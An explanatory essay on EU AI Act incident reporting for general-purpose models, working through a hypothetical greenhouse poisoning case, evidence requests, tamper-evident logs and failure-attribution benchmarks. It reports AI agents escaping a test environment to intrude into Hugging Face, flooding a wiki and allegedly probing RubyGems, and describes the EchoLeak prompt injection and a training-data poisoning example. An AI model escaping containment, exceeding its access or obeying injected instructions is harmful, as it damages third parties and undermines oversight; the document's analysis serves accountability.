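The Commission published its template for model providers on 4 November 2025, and its fields follow the information required under Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Measure 9.2 lists that information in nine items:

1. the start and end dates of the incident, or the best approximation
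2. the harm, and the victim or affected group
3. the chain of events that directly or indirectly led to the incident
4. the model involved
5. a description of the available material on the model's involvement
6. what the provider has done or intends to do in response
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. a root cause analysis
9. any patterns from the provider's monitoring that are probably connected to the incident, such as data on near misses

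Only the first seven are due in the first report. For each, the provider gives what it knows and must record what information it lacks. The level of detail depends on the incident's severity. If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, one report can cover them all, but it must meet the deadline for the earliest incident.

The chain of events lists what happened in order, while the root cause analysis explains why the model produced its output. In the greenhouse case, the chain might be that the software fetched a safety sheet, the model wrote that no ventilation was needed, and the customer sprayed with the greenhouse shut. The analysis would examine whether the model wrote that because of the sheet, the ban on caveats, something it learned in training, or a combination of these.

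In practice the two are harder to keep apart, because someone has to decide where the chain of events begins. If the provider starts with the day the retailer put the old sheet in its folder, the retailer appears to have caused the accident. If it starts with the customer's question, the model's answer appears to be the first thing that went wrong. Both accounts could be accurate, and the provider could write either one without a root cause analysis. An official reading a first report should pay attention to its opening event, because the provider may have chosen it before testing anything.

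The template seems to have no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, judging by the law firm act legal's remark that one would expect such a field. The form for high-risk systems has one. Without it, an official who opens a report with an empty root cause section cannot immediately tell whether the analysis is still to come or the provider has failed to supply it. A line at the top stating the report's stage would solve this.

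Commitment 9 also has no procedure for withdrawing a report. If the provider learned in week three that the customer had never read the assistant's answer, it would presumably say so in its next update and ask the AI Office to close the case. That possibility is one more reason to word the first report as a suspicion.

### "Not an admission of wrongdoing"

One of the code's recitals states that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing." Another states that the AI Office will treat what providers send as confidential under Article 78 of the Act.

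The first assurance is reasonable protection against the argument that a company would not have filed a report unless it thought it was at fault. A provider may have to report on suspicion alone, so reporting proves very little. But the recital is part of a voluntary code and cannot bind a court hearing a damages claim. It also covers only the act of reporting, not the report's contents. If the final report shows that the provider knew for months that its model gave outdated safety advice, an injured customer's lawyer would want to read it despite the recital's wording on admissions.

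act legal compares the principle to the rules on data breaches, where a notification does not automatically lead to sanctions, but leaves open whether it will hold in practice for AI incidents. Reports filed early probably carry less risk than late ones. A first report contains few conclusions, while a missed deadline is a fault in its own right.

### What OpenAI reported in 2026

Three incidents in 2026 show how OpenAI may have applied these rules. All three involved OpenAI's own agents rather than another company's product, so there was little doubt about whose model was involved. It was less clear whether the events counted as serious incidents.

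The clearest case was the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models broke out of their closed environment and got into some of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed this both publicly and to the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026). The intrusion fits the code's five-day category for cyberattacks fairly well, at least if the breach counts as serious.

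The second incident fits much less well. OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on DSEwiki, a dormant German-language wiki. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the code sets deadlines for security breaches and for serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' posts is not clearly either. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) reaches much the same view after examining the Act's definition. Nobody had died, critical infrastructure kept running, no published account described a breach of fundamental-rights law, and the damage to property was far from serious.

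Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. According to Hennis, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed on 7 September that the company had filed a serious incident report about it, but did not give the report's date or the article it was filed under. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported it. Both accounts refer to the same Commission warning that reporting is not a box-ticking exercise, so one of them may have misunderstood which incident the Commission meant. Euractiv's version seems somewhat more likely because its reporter was in contact with a Commission spokesperson, although the confirmation he received was about a different case.

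If Hennis is right, OpenAI reported an event that it could have argued was below the threshold. He suggests that the code's recital made reporting easier, and that a narrow reading would have looked bad just after the company had promised to disclose more. If Euractiv is right, OpenAI took the narrow reading, which the law arguably allowed.

Euractiv had asked about an incident involving RubyGems, a registry from which programmers download software packages. In September, independent security researchers published an account of how OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May, including by trying to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts to exploit flaws. The Commission's spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident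 and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report.

Whether OpenAI had to file a report depends on the disputed facts. If the agents broke in, the event looks like a cyberattack, and the five-day limit could apply. If they tried and failed, it was probably what the code calls a near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The code requires providers to consider near misses when they assess risks and review their safety framework, but it does not require them to report a near miss by itself. If the agents only downloaded public files, there was nothing to report. Euractiv inferred from the three cases together that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly restrictively.

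RubyGems also shows a problem that can arise when the reporting deadline runs from the provider's awareness. The agents were active in May and the researchers published in September. If OpenAI learned of its agents' part only from the researchers, the five days began about four months after the event, and a report in September could still have been on time. Hennis notes that the code mentions monitoring public forums and software repositories as one way to track a model after release. A provider that did this seriously might have found both the wiki posts and the RubyGems activity earlier, and its five days would then have started earlier too. This creates a slightly perverse incentive to monitor less, which the AI Office would have to counter by asking what monitoring the provider had in place.

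### Models that are not on the market

Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the AI Act, but that future incidents may not be. Their concern is largely whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Bertuzzi raised the same question about models that escape from a test environment. Lawyers cited in The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) think the Act's research exemption excludes testing from its scope.

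The text of the Act largely supports the view that Article 55 does not require companies to report incidents caused by unreleased models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before they are placed on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes a model that breaks out of a closed environment. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. On this reading, a company whose unreleased model hacks a hospital would not breach Article 55 by failing to report it, though it may have many other legal problems.

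Andrš (2026) took the opposite side in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published a month before Bastians and Herbosch's paper. She argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases to the public. The question was practical because, according to OpenAI's own technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role at Hugging Face.

Several passages support her. Recital 115, as the European Commission reproduces it, covers incidents caused by a model's development as well as its use, and most development comes before release. Samwald and colleagues apply Commitment 9 to a model's entire lifecycle, which they say elsewhere in the code includes development before the model is on the market. In their glossary, one model can have many versions, some with fewer safeguards, and "use" includes use by the provider. A provider that tests a stripped-down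 version of a model it already sells would therefore struggle to argue that the test version is a different model.

For versions of a released model, her side seems to have the better argument. The argument is weaker for a model that the company never intends to release, because a recital cannot override an article and the Act's definitions take precedence over the code. But under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when the provider builds it into its own product. Purely internal processes are exempt only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that a commercial service depends on might therefore count even though no customer uses it directly.

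This also suggests how a repeat of the Hugging Face intrusion might go unreported. A company has to report its released models' involvement in an attack, but if only an unreleased research model is involved, the company could cite the exemption, even if the damage is the same.

None of this would help the provider in the greenhouse case, because its model was on the market and in the retailer's shop.

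### A first report on the greenhouse accident

On 3 November, the provider of the main model could send the AI Office a report. It would first state that this is an initial report about serious harm to health, that the software firm's email arrived on 19 October, and that staff found the exchange in the logs on 27 October. It would then add that it suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model's answer contributed to the harm.

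| Item | What the provider reports | What it does not yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | The customer asked the question and fell ill on 12 October. | Whether other customers received the same advice earlier |
| Harm and victim | One customer went to hospital after breathing disinfectant fumes. The report omits the customer's name. | The diagnosis, the length of the stay and any lasting injury |
| Chain of events | The customer asked a shop's assistant whether a disinfectant needed ventilation. The model received the question, a passage from a safety sheet and an instruction to answer briefly without caveats. It wrote that no ventilation was needed. According to the software firm, the customer then sprayed with the door and vents shut. | Why the software fetched that sheet, and whether anyone or anything checked the answer before the customer saw it |
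| Model | The model's name and exact version, and the settings of the request | Whether the assistant uses any other company's model |
| Material | The log of the request and the answer; the software firm's email; the manufacturer's current safety sheet | What the product's own logs show, and when the retailer added the old sheet |
| Response | The provider has saved the log from routine deletion and asked the software firm to keep its records. It plans to rerun the request with the current sheet, and again without the ban on caveats. It has not changed the model. | Whether the model needs a change |
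| Recommendation | The national authority should make sure that the retailer removes the old sheet, and ask the software firm to check the folders of its other customers. | How many shops use the assistant, and how many have outdated sheets |

The report would end with a note that the root cause analysis and any monitoring data will follow.

The wording of the chain of events matters most. The provider should say that its model "wrote" the answer, which is accurate whatever the cause, rather than that it "correctly repeated an outdated document supplied by the retailer". The second description may turn out to be true, but on 3 November the provider knows from the log only that the sheet was in the model's input and that the answer agreed with it. It does not know whether the model would have answered differently without the sheet. "Repeated" implies that the answer came from the sheet, which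 is for the root cause analysis to determine. For the same reason, the provider should not write that its model caused the accident.

The report doesn't mention the checker because the main model's provider may not know it exists. At best, the provider can ask whether the assistant uses other models and whether anything checked the answer. The provider's first update would be due by 1 December and the next by 29 December. If it then resolved the incident on 15 January, the final report would be due by 16 March, five months after the accident.

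The software firm, the retailer or the hospital has most of the missing information. If the December update left the right-hand column unchanged, the AI Office could not tell whether the provider had failed to ask or the others had refused to answer. The provider should therefore record each request it makes and each reply it gets, and include these records in the update.

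## Getting the evidence from deployers and downstream providers

When the main model's provider files its first report on 3 November, the software firm, the retailer, the customer and the hospital still hold most of the records it needs. The AI Act gives a model provider no general right to demand these records, so whether it gets them depends largely on what its contracts say and how quickly it asks.

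### Nine kinds of record

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information available in a particular case. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in the agent's behaviour, such as overlooking part of its input. The term does not imply a human-like mind. According to the paper, the system prompt helps to test for system factors, fetched documents help to test for contextual factors, and the model's written reasoning helps to test for all three.

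In the greenhouse case, the old sheet is a contextual factor, the ban on caveats is a system factor, and the missing warning may be a cognitive error. These categories are good for coming up with hypotheses but less useful for deciding whom to ask, because "system" includes both the model provider's training and the software firm's prompt. The paper's list of records covers only the agent and its tools. To judge causation, an investigator also needs to know what the person did with the answer and what harm followed.

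| Record | Who has it in the greenhouse case | What nobody can settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Model provider | Whether a rerun tests the model that gave the answer |
| System prompt in force that day | Software firm; model provider's log | Whether the ban on caveats suppressed a warning |
| Whole conversation | Software firm; model provider's log | Whether the customer's wording or an earlier answer led to this one |
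| Retrieved passages and their source | Passages in the model provider's log; folder with the retailer; search index with the software firm | Whether the error came from the sheet, and whether the search could have found the current one |
| Tool calls and results | Software firm | Whether the model made a wrong request or received a wrong result |
| Filter decisions | Software firm; the checking model's company | Whether a safeguard failed, and what text it had to work with |
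| Agent framework version | Software firm | Whether the software cut or changed text on its way to or from the model |
| What the human did next | Customer | Whether anybody relied on the answer |
| Proof of the harm | Hospital; customer | Whether fumes caused the illness, and whether it was serious |

Without such records, Ezell and colleagues could not fully explain EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public information showed that the product's filters had missed the email, but not whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. A developer would probably fix those two problems differently.

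Other methods have the same limitation. A fault tree works backwards from a harm through the combinations of failures that could have produced it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites a demonstration by Mylius in which language models inferred candidate causes from incident reports, but describes the field as still at an early stage. Candidate causes are easy to list for the greenhouse accident too, but investigators need the records to rule some of them out.

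### What the provider's own log covers

The provider already has more of this than one might expect. Because everything reaches the model as one run of text, a complete log of the request contains the system prompt, the fetched passage and the question exactly as the model received them. (It will have no such log if privacy law or a zero-retention contract stopped it from keeping one, or if the customer runs the model on its own computers. For that last case, *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) recommends that the makers of the software add an optional log of full prompts and answers.)

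But the log ends where the answer leaves the provider's servers. It cannot show whether a checker examined the answer or a program shortened it. It also contains only the passages the search returned, so it cannot show whether the current sheet was in the folder too.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates this division with an invented case in which a financial firm's assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the prompts, documents and logs, and finds that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own. The model provider has the weights and training data, and traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The regulator has only the outputs, so it can show that the behaviour is harmful but not where it comes from. In the greenhouse case, the model provider could likewise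 find outdated advice in its training data and still not know what the retailer's folder contributed.

Investigators also need to be able to match records from different companies. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) notes that a citation such as "in-3" identifies an input only if the investigator can tie that label to a particular record. Suppose the assistant's log lists document 118 as the source of the passage, but the software firm has since rebuilt its index and 118 is now the current sheet. An investigator who looked it up would wrongly conclude that the assistant had fetched the right document. The software firm therefore needs to supply the index as it was when the assistant fetched the passage, along with the log.

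The record is often weakest on what people did. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on a security incident with an AI agent should contain. It separates the autonomy an agent has by design from the autonomy it exercised. A product's manual may state that an employee approves every answer when in practice nobody reads them. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a standard from OWASP, a software-security organisation, under which logs should record who approved an action, when, and with what outcome. No employee reviewed the greenhouse answer, so the investigator has to ask the customer what they did.

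### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The company that runs the product can usually edit this file too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, has identified the integrity of such records as a gap.

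Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a prototype that makes later changes detectable. For each action, it records what the model proposed, which safety rules applied, whether a human approved, what ran and what changed. It also records which documents, software versions and other agents were involved. The protection comes from hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a record, and even a tiny change to the record produces a different code. Each entry *e*ᵢ in the log contains the hash of the one before it:

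*e*ᵢ.prev = *H*(*e*ᵢ₋₁)

If somebody edits an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The prototype also computes a joint hash for each batch of entries and publishes it on a public blockchain, where the operator cannot change it.

The researchers tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine out of ten edits and deletions, but missed those to the final entry, which has no successor. The batch hashes caught these. Only publication exposed a forked log, in which the operator keeps two versions that are each consistent. The whole system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so overhead is hardly an objection.

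Such a log can still be incomplete, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. If the operator loses the stored content, the hash proves only that the content existed. Verification also requires the operator to hand over the content, which Bindschaedler and colleagues leave to a separate agreement.

In the greenhouse accident, part of the software firm's log can be checked against the model provider's own log. The prompt and passage in the firm's log should match the text that reached the model, and any difference would need explaining. The model provider has no record of the checker's verdict, but the company behind the checking model may have one.

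Researchers disagree on whether to keep the model's written reasoning, the text that some models produce before they answer. Ezell and colleagues would keep it, as would Pustozerova and colleagues. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out, partly because it varies between models and partly because model providers may forbid their customers to log it. A provider investigating its own model has no such problem and should keep it. However, as Ezell and colleagues warn, written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its output. A line in the reasoning about the safety sheet would suggest, but not prove, that the answer came from the sheet.

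### What the law gives a model provider

The EU code (Samwald et al.) requires providers to monitor outside sources. Measure 9.1 also requires them to tell downstream providers, users and others about any direct reporting channels. This may bring in tips like the software firm's email, but the senders don't have to answer further questions.

Measure 10.1 requires a provider to document how its model fits into AI systems only "insofar as" the provider is aware of this. A provider that never asks its customers about their search software or checkers therefore has less to describe, which gives it a slight incentive not to ask. However, one of the code's recitals recognises that cooperation with downstream providers may involve agreements to share information. Measure 9.4 requires the provider to keep what it gathers on serious incidents for at least five years, but this does not preserve logs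 held by the software firm.

Deployers have firmer duties, but only if their system is high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the Act as it now stands. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, meaning the maker of the system, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. If the garden assistant were high-risk, the retailer would have to report a serious incident to the software firm, but Article 26 would not require either of them to tell the company that developed the model.

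Keeping the logs for six months would have been barely enough here, since it would have preserved the exchange of 12 October until 12 April, after the final report was due. But Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act's rules on logs do not specify fields for tool calls or for delegation between agents, and that six months may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent gradually.

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and assistance that the system's provider needs to comply with the Act, so it obliges the model provider to help the system's provider and not the reverse. The requirement covers only high-risk systems, and it exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. The AI Office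 may recommend voluntary contract terms under the same paragraph. Those terms could cover incident evidence in both directions, although the sentence that allows them mentions tools and components but not models.

The July 2026 amendments also let the AI Office order a company to retain data and documents, but only for systems that the Office alone oversees, and the garden assistant is not one of them.

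### Twenty-four hours, and copying before repairing

In its draft guidance on high-risk systems, the European Commission interprets "immediately" in Article 26 to mean within 24 hours. If the system's provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer may treat it as unreachable and must take over its reporting duties. In the same draft, the Commission also expects providers to respond to the authorities within 24 hours.

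In the greenhouse case, the model provider first heard from the software firm a week after the accident. If the retailer had learned of the accident the day it happened and each company had passed the news on within 24 hours, the model provider would have known by 14 October, and the folder would probably still have been intact.

The draft also explains Article 73(6), which requires the maker of a high-risk system to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission reads "altering" broadly, and its examples include software updates, configuration changes, switching off monitoring tools and modifying log files. The rule does not forbid repairs, as long as the maker informs the authorities first. Commitment 9 of the code has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models, but a careful provider would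 follow the same practice.

Preserving evidence can conflict with safety. The retailer should remove the old sheet at once, because the next customer may ask the same question, but the folder with the old sheet in it is the best evidence of what the search could have found. The retailer can copy the folder first, which takes minutes. The copy should include the search index and the dates of the files, because the old sheet alone would not show whether its replacement was there too. The software firm should likewise save the existing prompt before it lifts the ban on caveats.

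### Why a customer may hold back

The software firm has good reasons not to answer fully. The injured customer may sue, and a prompt that bans caveats could help the customer's case. Ezell and colleagues observe that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting and sharing what happened. The prompt and the search design may also be trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that companies may under-report incidents for fear of exposing such secrets, and that an attacker might even cause an incident to force confidential information into a report.

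The firm may also reasonably suspect that the model provider is collecting material for its own defence, since every fault the provider finds in the folder or the prompt makes its model look better.

The firm or the retailer could mislead an investigator using only genuine documents. The firm could send a summary of the log, or the current prompt instead of the one from 12 October. It could also send the one bad answer and leave out the thirty in which the assistant did warn other customers about fumes, which would make the model look worse than it was. The retailer could remove the old sheet before sending its folder. Investigators can make this harder by requesting named records, in their original form and as they stood on a given date, rather than "anything relevant".

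Pustozerova and colleagues point out that aviation has dealt with this problem. EU aviation law requires reporting, but it also requires identifying details to be removed and has a policy of not punishing the person who reports. A model provider can copy some of this in a contract, but it cannot promise that a court will do the same.

### What a contract can add

The best time to agree on evidence is before there has been an accident. Useful terms would require the software firm to:

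- inform the provider within 24 hours of learning that its product may have contributed to serious harm
- suspend automatic deletion when either side gives notice, and copy prompts, folders and settings before changing them
- supply records in their original form, with identifiers, times and a hash of each file
- obtain the same promises from its own customers and from the suppliers of any other models.

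The last term matters because the retailer has no contract with the model provider. In return, the provider could promise to share its own log of the exchange and to use the firm's records only for investigating and reporting the incident. It could also promise not to cut the firm off just for coming forward.

Confidentiality is easier to offer if the firm can disclose a few records without revealing the rest. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each event has its own encryption key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. The firm could then disclose the greenhouse exchange and keep other customers' conversations private.

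Even good contract terms have limits. A confidentiality clause cannot keep records from a regulator or court that has the power to demand them, and a duty to preserve logs achieves nothing if the product never created any. Harsh penalties may discourage customers from reporting accidents, and the provider often has no other way to learn of them. A milder option is for the provider to tell its customers that it will note every refusal to share evidence in its next update to the AI Office, which gives them some reason to answer.

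### An evidence request for the greenhouse accident

The provider could send the software firm this request on 4 November:

> We are investigating an answer that your assistant gave on 12 October about ventilation for a greenhouse disinfectant. Please suspend automatic deletion, and copy anything before you change it. Please send original records, remove other customers' names, and tell us if a record does not exist or you do not wish to share it. In return, we will send you our log of the exchange.
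>
> 1. The assistant's full log of the conversation, with times and request identifiers, up to the text on the customer's screen
> 2. The model name and settings that the assistant used
> 3. The system prompt in force on 12 October, and any later changes
> 4. The retailer's folder and your search index as they stood that day, with file dates and the list of passages that the search returned
> 5. The calls that the assistant made to any other tools, with the results
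> 6. The name of any other model or filter that examined the answer, the text it received and its verdict
> 7. The version of the software that assembled the input and displayed the answer, including any setting that shortens text
> 8. Other answers from the assistant about the same product since the old sheet entered the folder
> 9. The customer's own account, if the customer is willing, of what they read and did, and the batch number of the bottle
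> 10. With the customer's consent, the hospital's diagnosis and the length of the stay

The batch number is easy to overlook. If the customer had used an old bottle with the old formula, the outdated sheet would have been correct, and something else might have caused the illness.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. The working memory of the chips that ran the model comes first and is long gone. The text that the model received comes next, and the provider has already saved it. Training data and weights last longest, and the provider has those too. The urgent items are therefore all with other companies:

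1. **The retailer's folder and the search index.** The ranking puts logs ahead of document stores, but here the retailer ought to delete the old sheet today.
2. **The assistant's log of the conversation.** Ezell and colleagues give 30 days as Anthropic's default period for storing inputs and outputs in 2025. If the software firm does the same, the log will disappear on 11 November.
3. **The log of any other model or filter.** Another company may hold it and delete it on a schedule of its own, without knowing that there has been an accident.

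## Locating the decisive step in the record

Suppose the software firm answers the provider's request in full. The provider then has a trace of the accident, which is the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs and tool calls in one run of a product. It still has to find the component and the step that made the run fail, a task engineers call failure attribution. Since 2025, researchers have tried to automate this task, mostly for multi-agent systems, in which several model-driven components (agents) pass work to one another. Their methods help organise an investigation, but they pick the wrong step too often to settle a dispute. The answer also depends on a tie-breaking rule, and the choice of rule can change which company gets the blame.

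### From a log to a chain of events

A log lists events in order of time, but an investigator needs to know which events fed into which. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, automate a procedure that a person could also follow by hand:

1. Write down what a successful answer would have needed, using only the original question, so that the failed run cannot influence the standard.
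2. Find the step at which the failure became visible.
3. Work backwards from there, linking each step to the earlier steps whose output it used, and drop everything else.
4. Go forwards through what remains, and mark where an error enters, spreads, changes or gets corrected.

In the greenhouse case, a successful answer had to say correctly whether the product in the customer's bottle needed ventilation. Six steps remain after removing any that the advice did not depend on. If the assistant had looked up the price, for example, that step would be removed.

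| Step | What happened | Whose part of the product | Effect on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asked about ventilation. | Customer | None yet |
| 2 | The search returned the old safety sheet. | Software firm's search, retailer's folder | A false statement enters. |
| 3 | The framework combined the sheet, the question and the ban on caveats. | Software firm | The false statement travels on, and a warning becomes less likely. |
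| 4 | The main model wrote that no ventilation was needed. | Main model's provider | The answer agrees with the sheet and contains no warning. |
| 5 | The checker passed the answer. | Second company | Nobody corrects the error. |
| 6 | The assistant displayed the answer. | Software firm | The failure becomes visible. |

Each entry in the last column needs evidence. *Fine-MFA* (2026) requires annotators to cite the records that support their choice and describe how the error spread. In its example, an agent misreads a grade, and the evidence includes both the grade on the page and the grade the agent wrote down. The provider can likewise cite the ventilation line in the old sheet, the matching line in the current sheet and the model's sentence. An official can then check the link without having to trust whoever identified it.

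### Which error counts as decisive

Most researchers look for the decisive error, and Liao and colleagues give the usual definition. A trace is a sequence of steps

τ = (*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*_L), with *x*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ)

where *a*ᵢ is the component that acted at step *i* and *u*ᵢ is what it produced. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now imagine that somebody had corrected step *i* and let the rest of the run follow from the correction, and call the result τ⁽ⁱ⁾. Step *i* is a decisive error if *Z*(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0. If several steps qualify, the earliest one wins:

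*i*\* = min { *i* : *Z*(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0 }, and the responsible component is *a*\* = *a*ᵢ\*

This is the but-for test applied one step at a time, with a tie-breaking rule added, so it too fails when two faults would each have been enough, such as the old sheet and the model's learned mistake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, deal with joint errors by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. That works for a long report that is partly wrong. It doesn't help with a yes-or-no question about ventilation, where correcting either fault alone would achieve nothing. (Some harms have no decisive step at all.)

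Researchers score the component and the step separately. Component accuracy, which most papers call agent accuracy, is the share of cases in which a method identifies the right component, *a*\*. Step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the right step, *i*\*. Step accuracy is usually much lower, because one component may act twenty times in a run and only one of those actions is the decisive error. A regulator needs to know both the component, which usually identifies the company, and the step, which identifies the behaviour that the company would have to fix.

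### The first benchmarks

Research on the problem grew quickly after Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published Who&When in 2025. This benchmark contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. A language model reads the log and tries to identify both. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites early accuracy results of 51% to 54% for the agent and only about 13% for the step. According to Wang and colleagues, step accuracy fell from an average of around 15% on traces of ten steps to almost zero on traces of nearly a hundred.

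Chen and colleagues suspected that the logs were part of the problem, because they recorded what each agent wrote but not what it received. They judged that in at least 21% of the 184 cases, nobody could reliably attribute the failure from such a log. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from three systems, with the full input at every step, the prompts, the tool logs and a working copy of the system. Their best method using only the trace identified the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%.

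They then repeated the test with less information. Without the inputs, step accuracy fell from 30% to 19%. When they also removed the description of the system and its settings, step accuracy fell to 17% and component accuracy fell to 54%. The paper's headline figure, that full traces improve accuracy "by up to 76%", is the relative gain in step accuracy from 17% to 30%.

So the records in the previous section's evidence request are worth obtaining, even though the result is still poor. The main model's provider has the full input for step 4, but it may have only a verdict for step 5. Without the text that the checker received, the provider would be in much the same position as someone reading a log that contains only outputs.

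TraceElephant reports that in Magentic-One, a system in which a central planner directs specialised agents, the method found 52% of the decisive steps that fell in the last third of a run but only 8% of those that fell in the first third. Early mistakes often show no effect until much later. This is a problem for cases like the greenhouse accident, because a search that returns the wrong document is typically an early mistake. A person can easily read through six steps, but an agent that plans a whole season's spraying might take hundreds.

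### The current scores, and how far to trust them

Two papers from October 2026 give more recent figures. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a wide range of systems on several benchmarks. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on part of Who&When. The table gives the highest score in either paper, so the two numbers in a row can belong to different systems.

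| Benchmark | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs (about 9 steps) | 68% | 52% |
| Who&When, long runs (about 29 steps) | 82% | 39% |
| TraceElephant | 71% | 38% |
| Who&When Pro | 69% | 72% |

The high step score on *Who&When Pro* is probably due in large part to how the researchers built the test. They replayed successful runs exactly up to some point and then injected an error, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that the injected errors can be easy to spot. They trained a simple word-counting classifier that reads one step at a time, so it cannot compare a step with anything before it. In runs of ALFAgent, a system that plays text games, the classifier picked the faulty step in all 311 cases, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1. The most predictive words were common ones such as "already"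 and "so".

Xu and Gao also fine-tuned models on the ALFAgent cases, where the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped right after the injected error. The models scored almost 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. The models had learned to detect where the text stopped, which would be useless in a real accident.

Errors that agents make unprompted are a fairer test of attribution tools than injected errors. On AFTraj, a benchmark that includes both, the word-counting classifier found 65.7% of injected errors but only 20% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 54.5% of the natural errors, though there were only 55 of them. A company that advertises an attribution tool with a score above 90% should therefore have to show whether the failures used to test it were natural or injected.

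Zheng and colleagues investigated why models are so bad at finding the decisive step. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its answer. With the best prompt, a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters named the right step in 14.3% of short runs, while a probe of the same model reached 47.6%. They conclude that the model encodes the answer but fails to express it, which they call a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. Strengthening the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the faulty step and the parts that write the answer raised the model's own score to 30.2%.

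This is plausible, but the probes may be getting too much credit. A probe is trained on labelled failures, so it may partly learn what labelled steps tend to look like. Xu and Gao's probe of another Qwen model found 77.8% of AFTraj's injected errors but only 30.9% of the natural ones. Zheng and colleagues could probe only small open models. With ordinary prompting, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 52.4% on the short runs, higher than any of their probes, so stronger models may already express much of what the small ones do not.

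### What such a score is worth in a regulatory file

The best score for locating the decisive step in the long runs was 39.3%. The percentages in Zheng and colleagues' results imply only 28 such runs, so that is 11 correct answers. If a provider's product resembled those in the test, the statement "automated analysis located the failure at step 14" in a root cause analysis would more likely be wrong than right. The provider can still file the finding as a lead, along with the tool's name, the number of times the provider ran it and every other step the tool identified.

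The component score of 82.1% (23 correct out of 28) looks far more useful, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 64% and 92%. Even at 82% accuracy, the wrong component would be named in nearly one case in five, and in a product with parts from several companies, that often means naming the wrong company.

A tool's errors may also be biased in one direction. *Verifying the Verifiers* addresses a coarser question about failures on a software benchmark: whether the agent failed or the task was defective. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.929 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is the maximum). The best model, which could run code and tests, reached 0.833. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's failures to defects in the task. If the same bias carries over to incidents, a model provider that used a weak tool would unintentionally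 blame its customer's documents too often.

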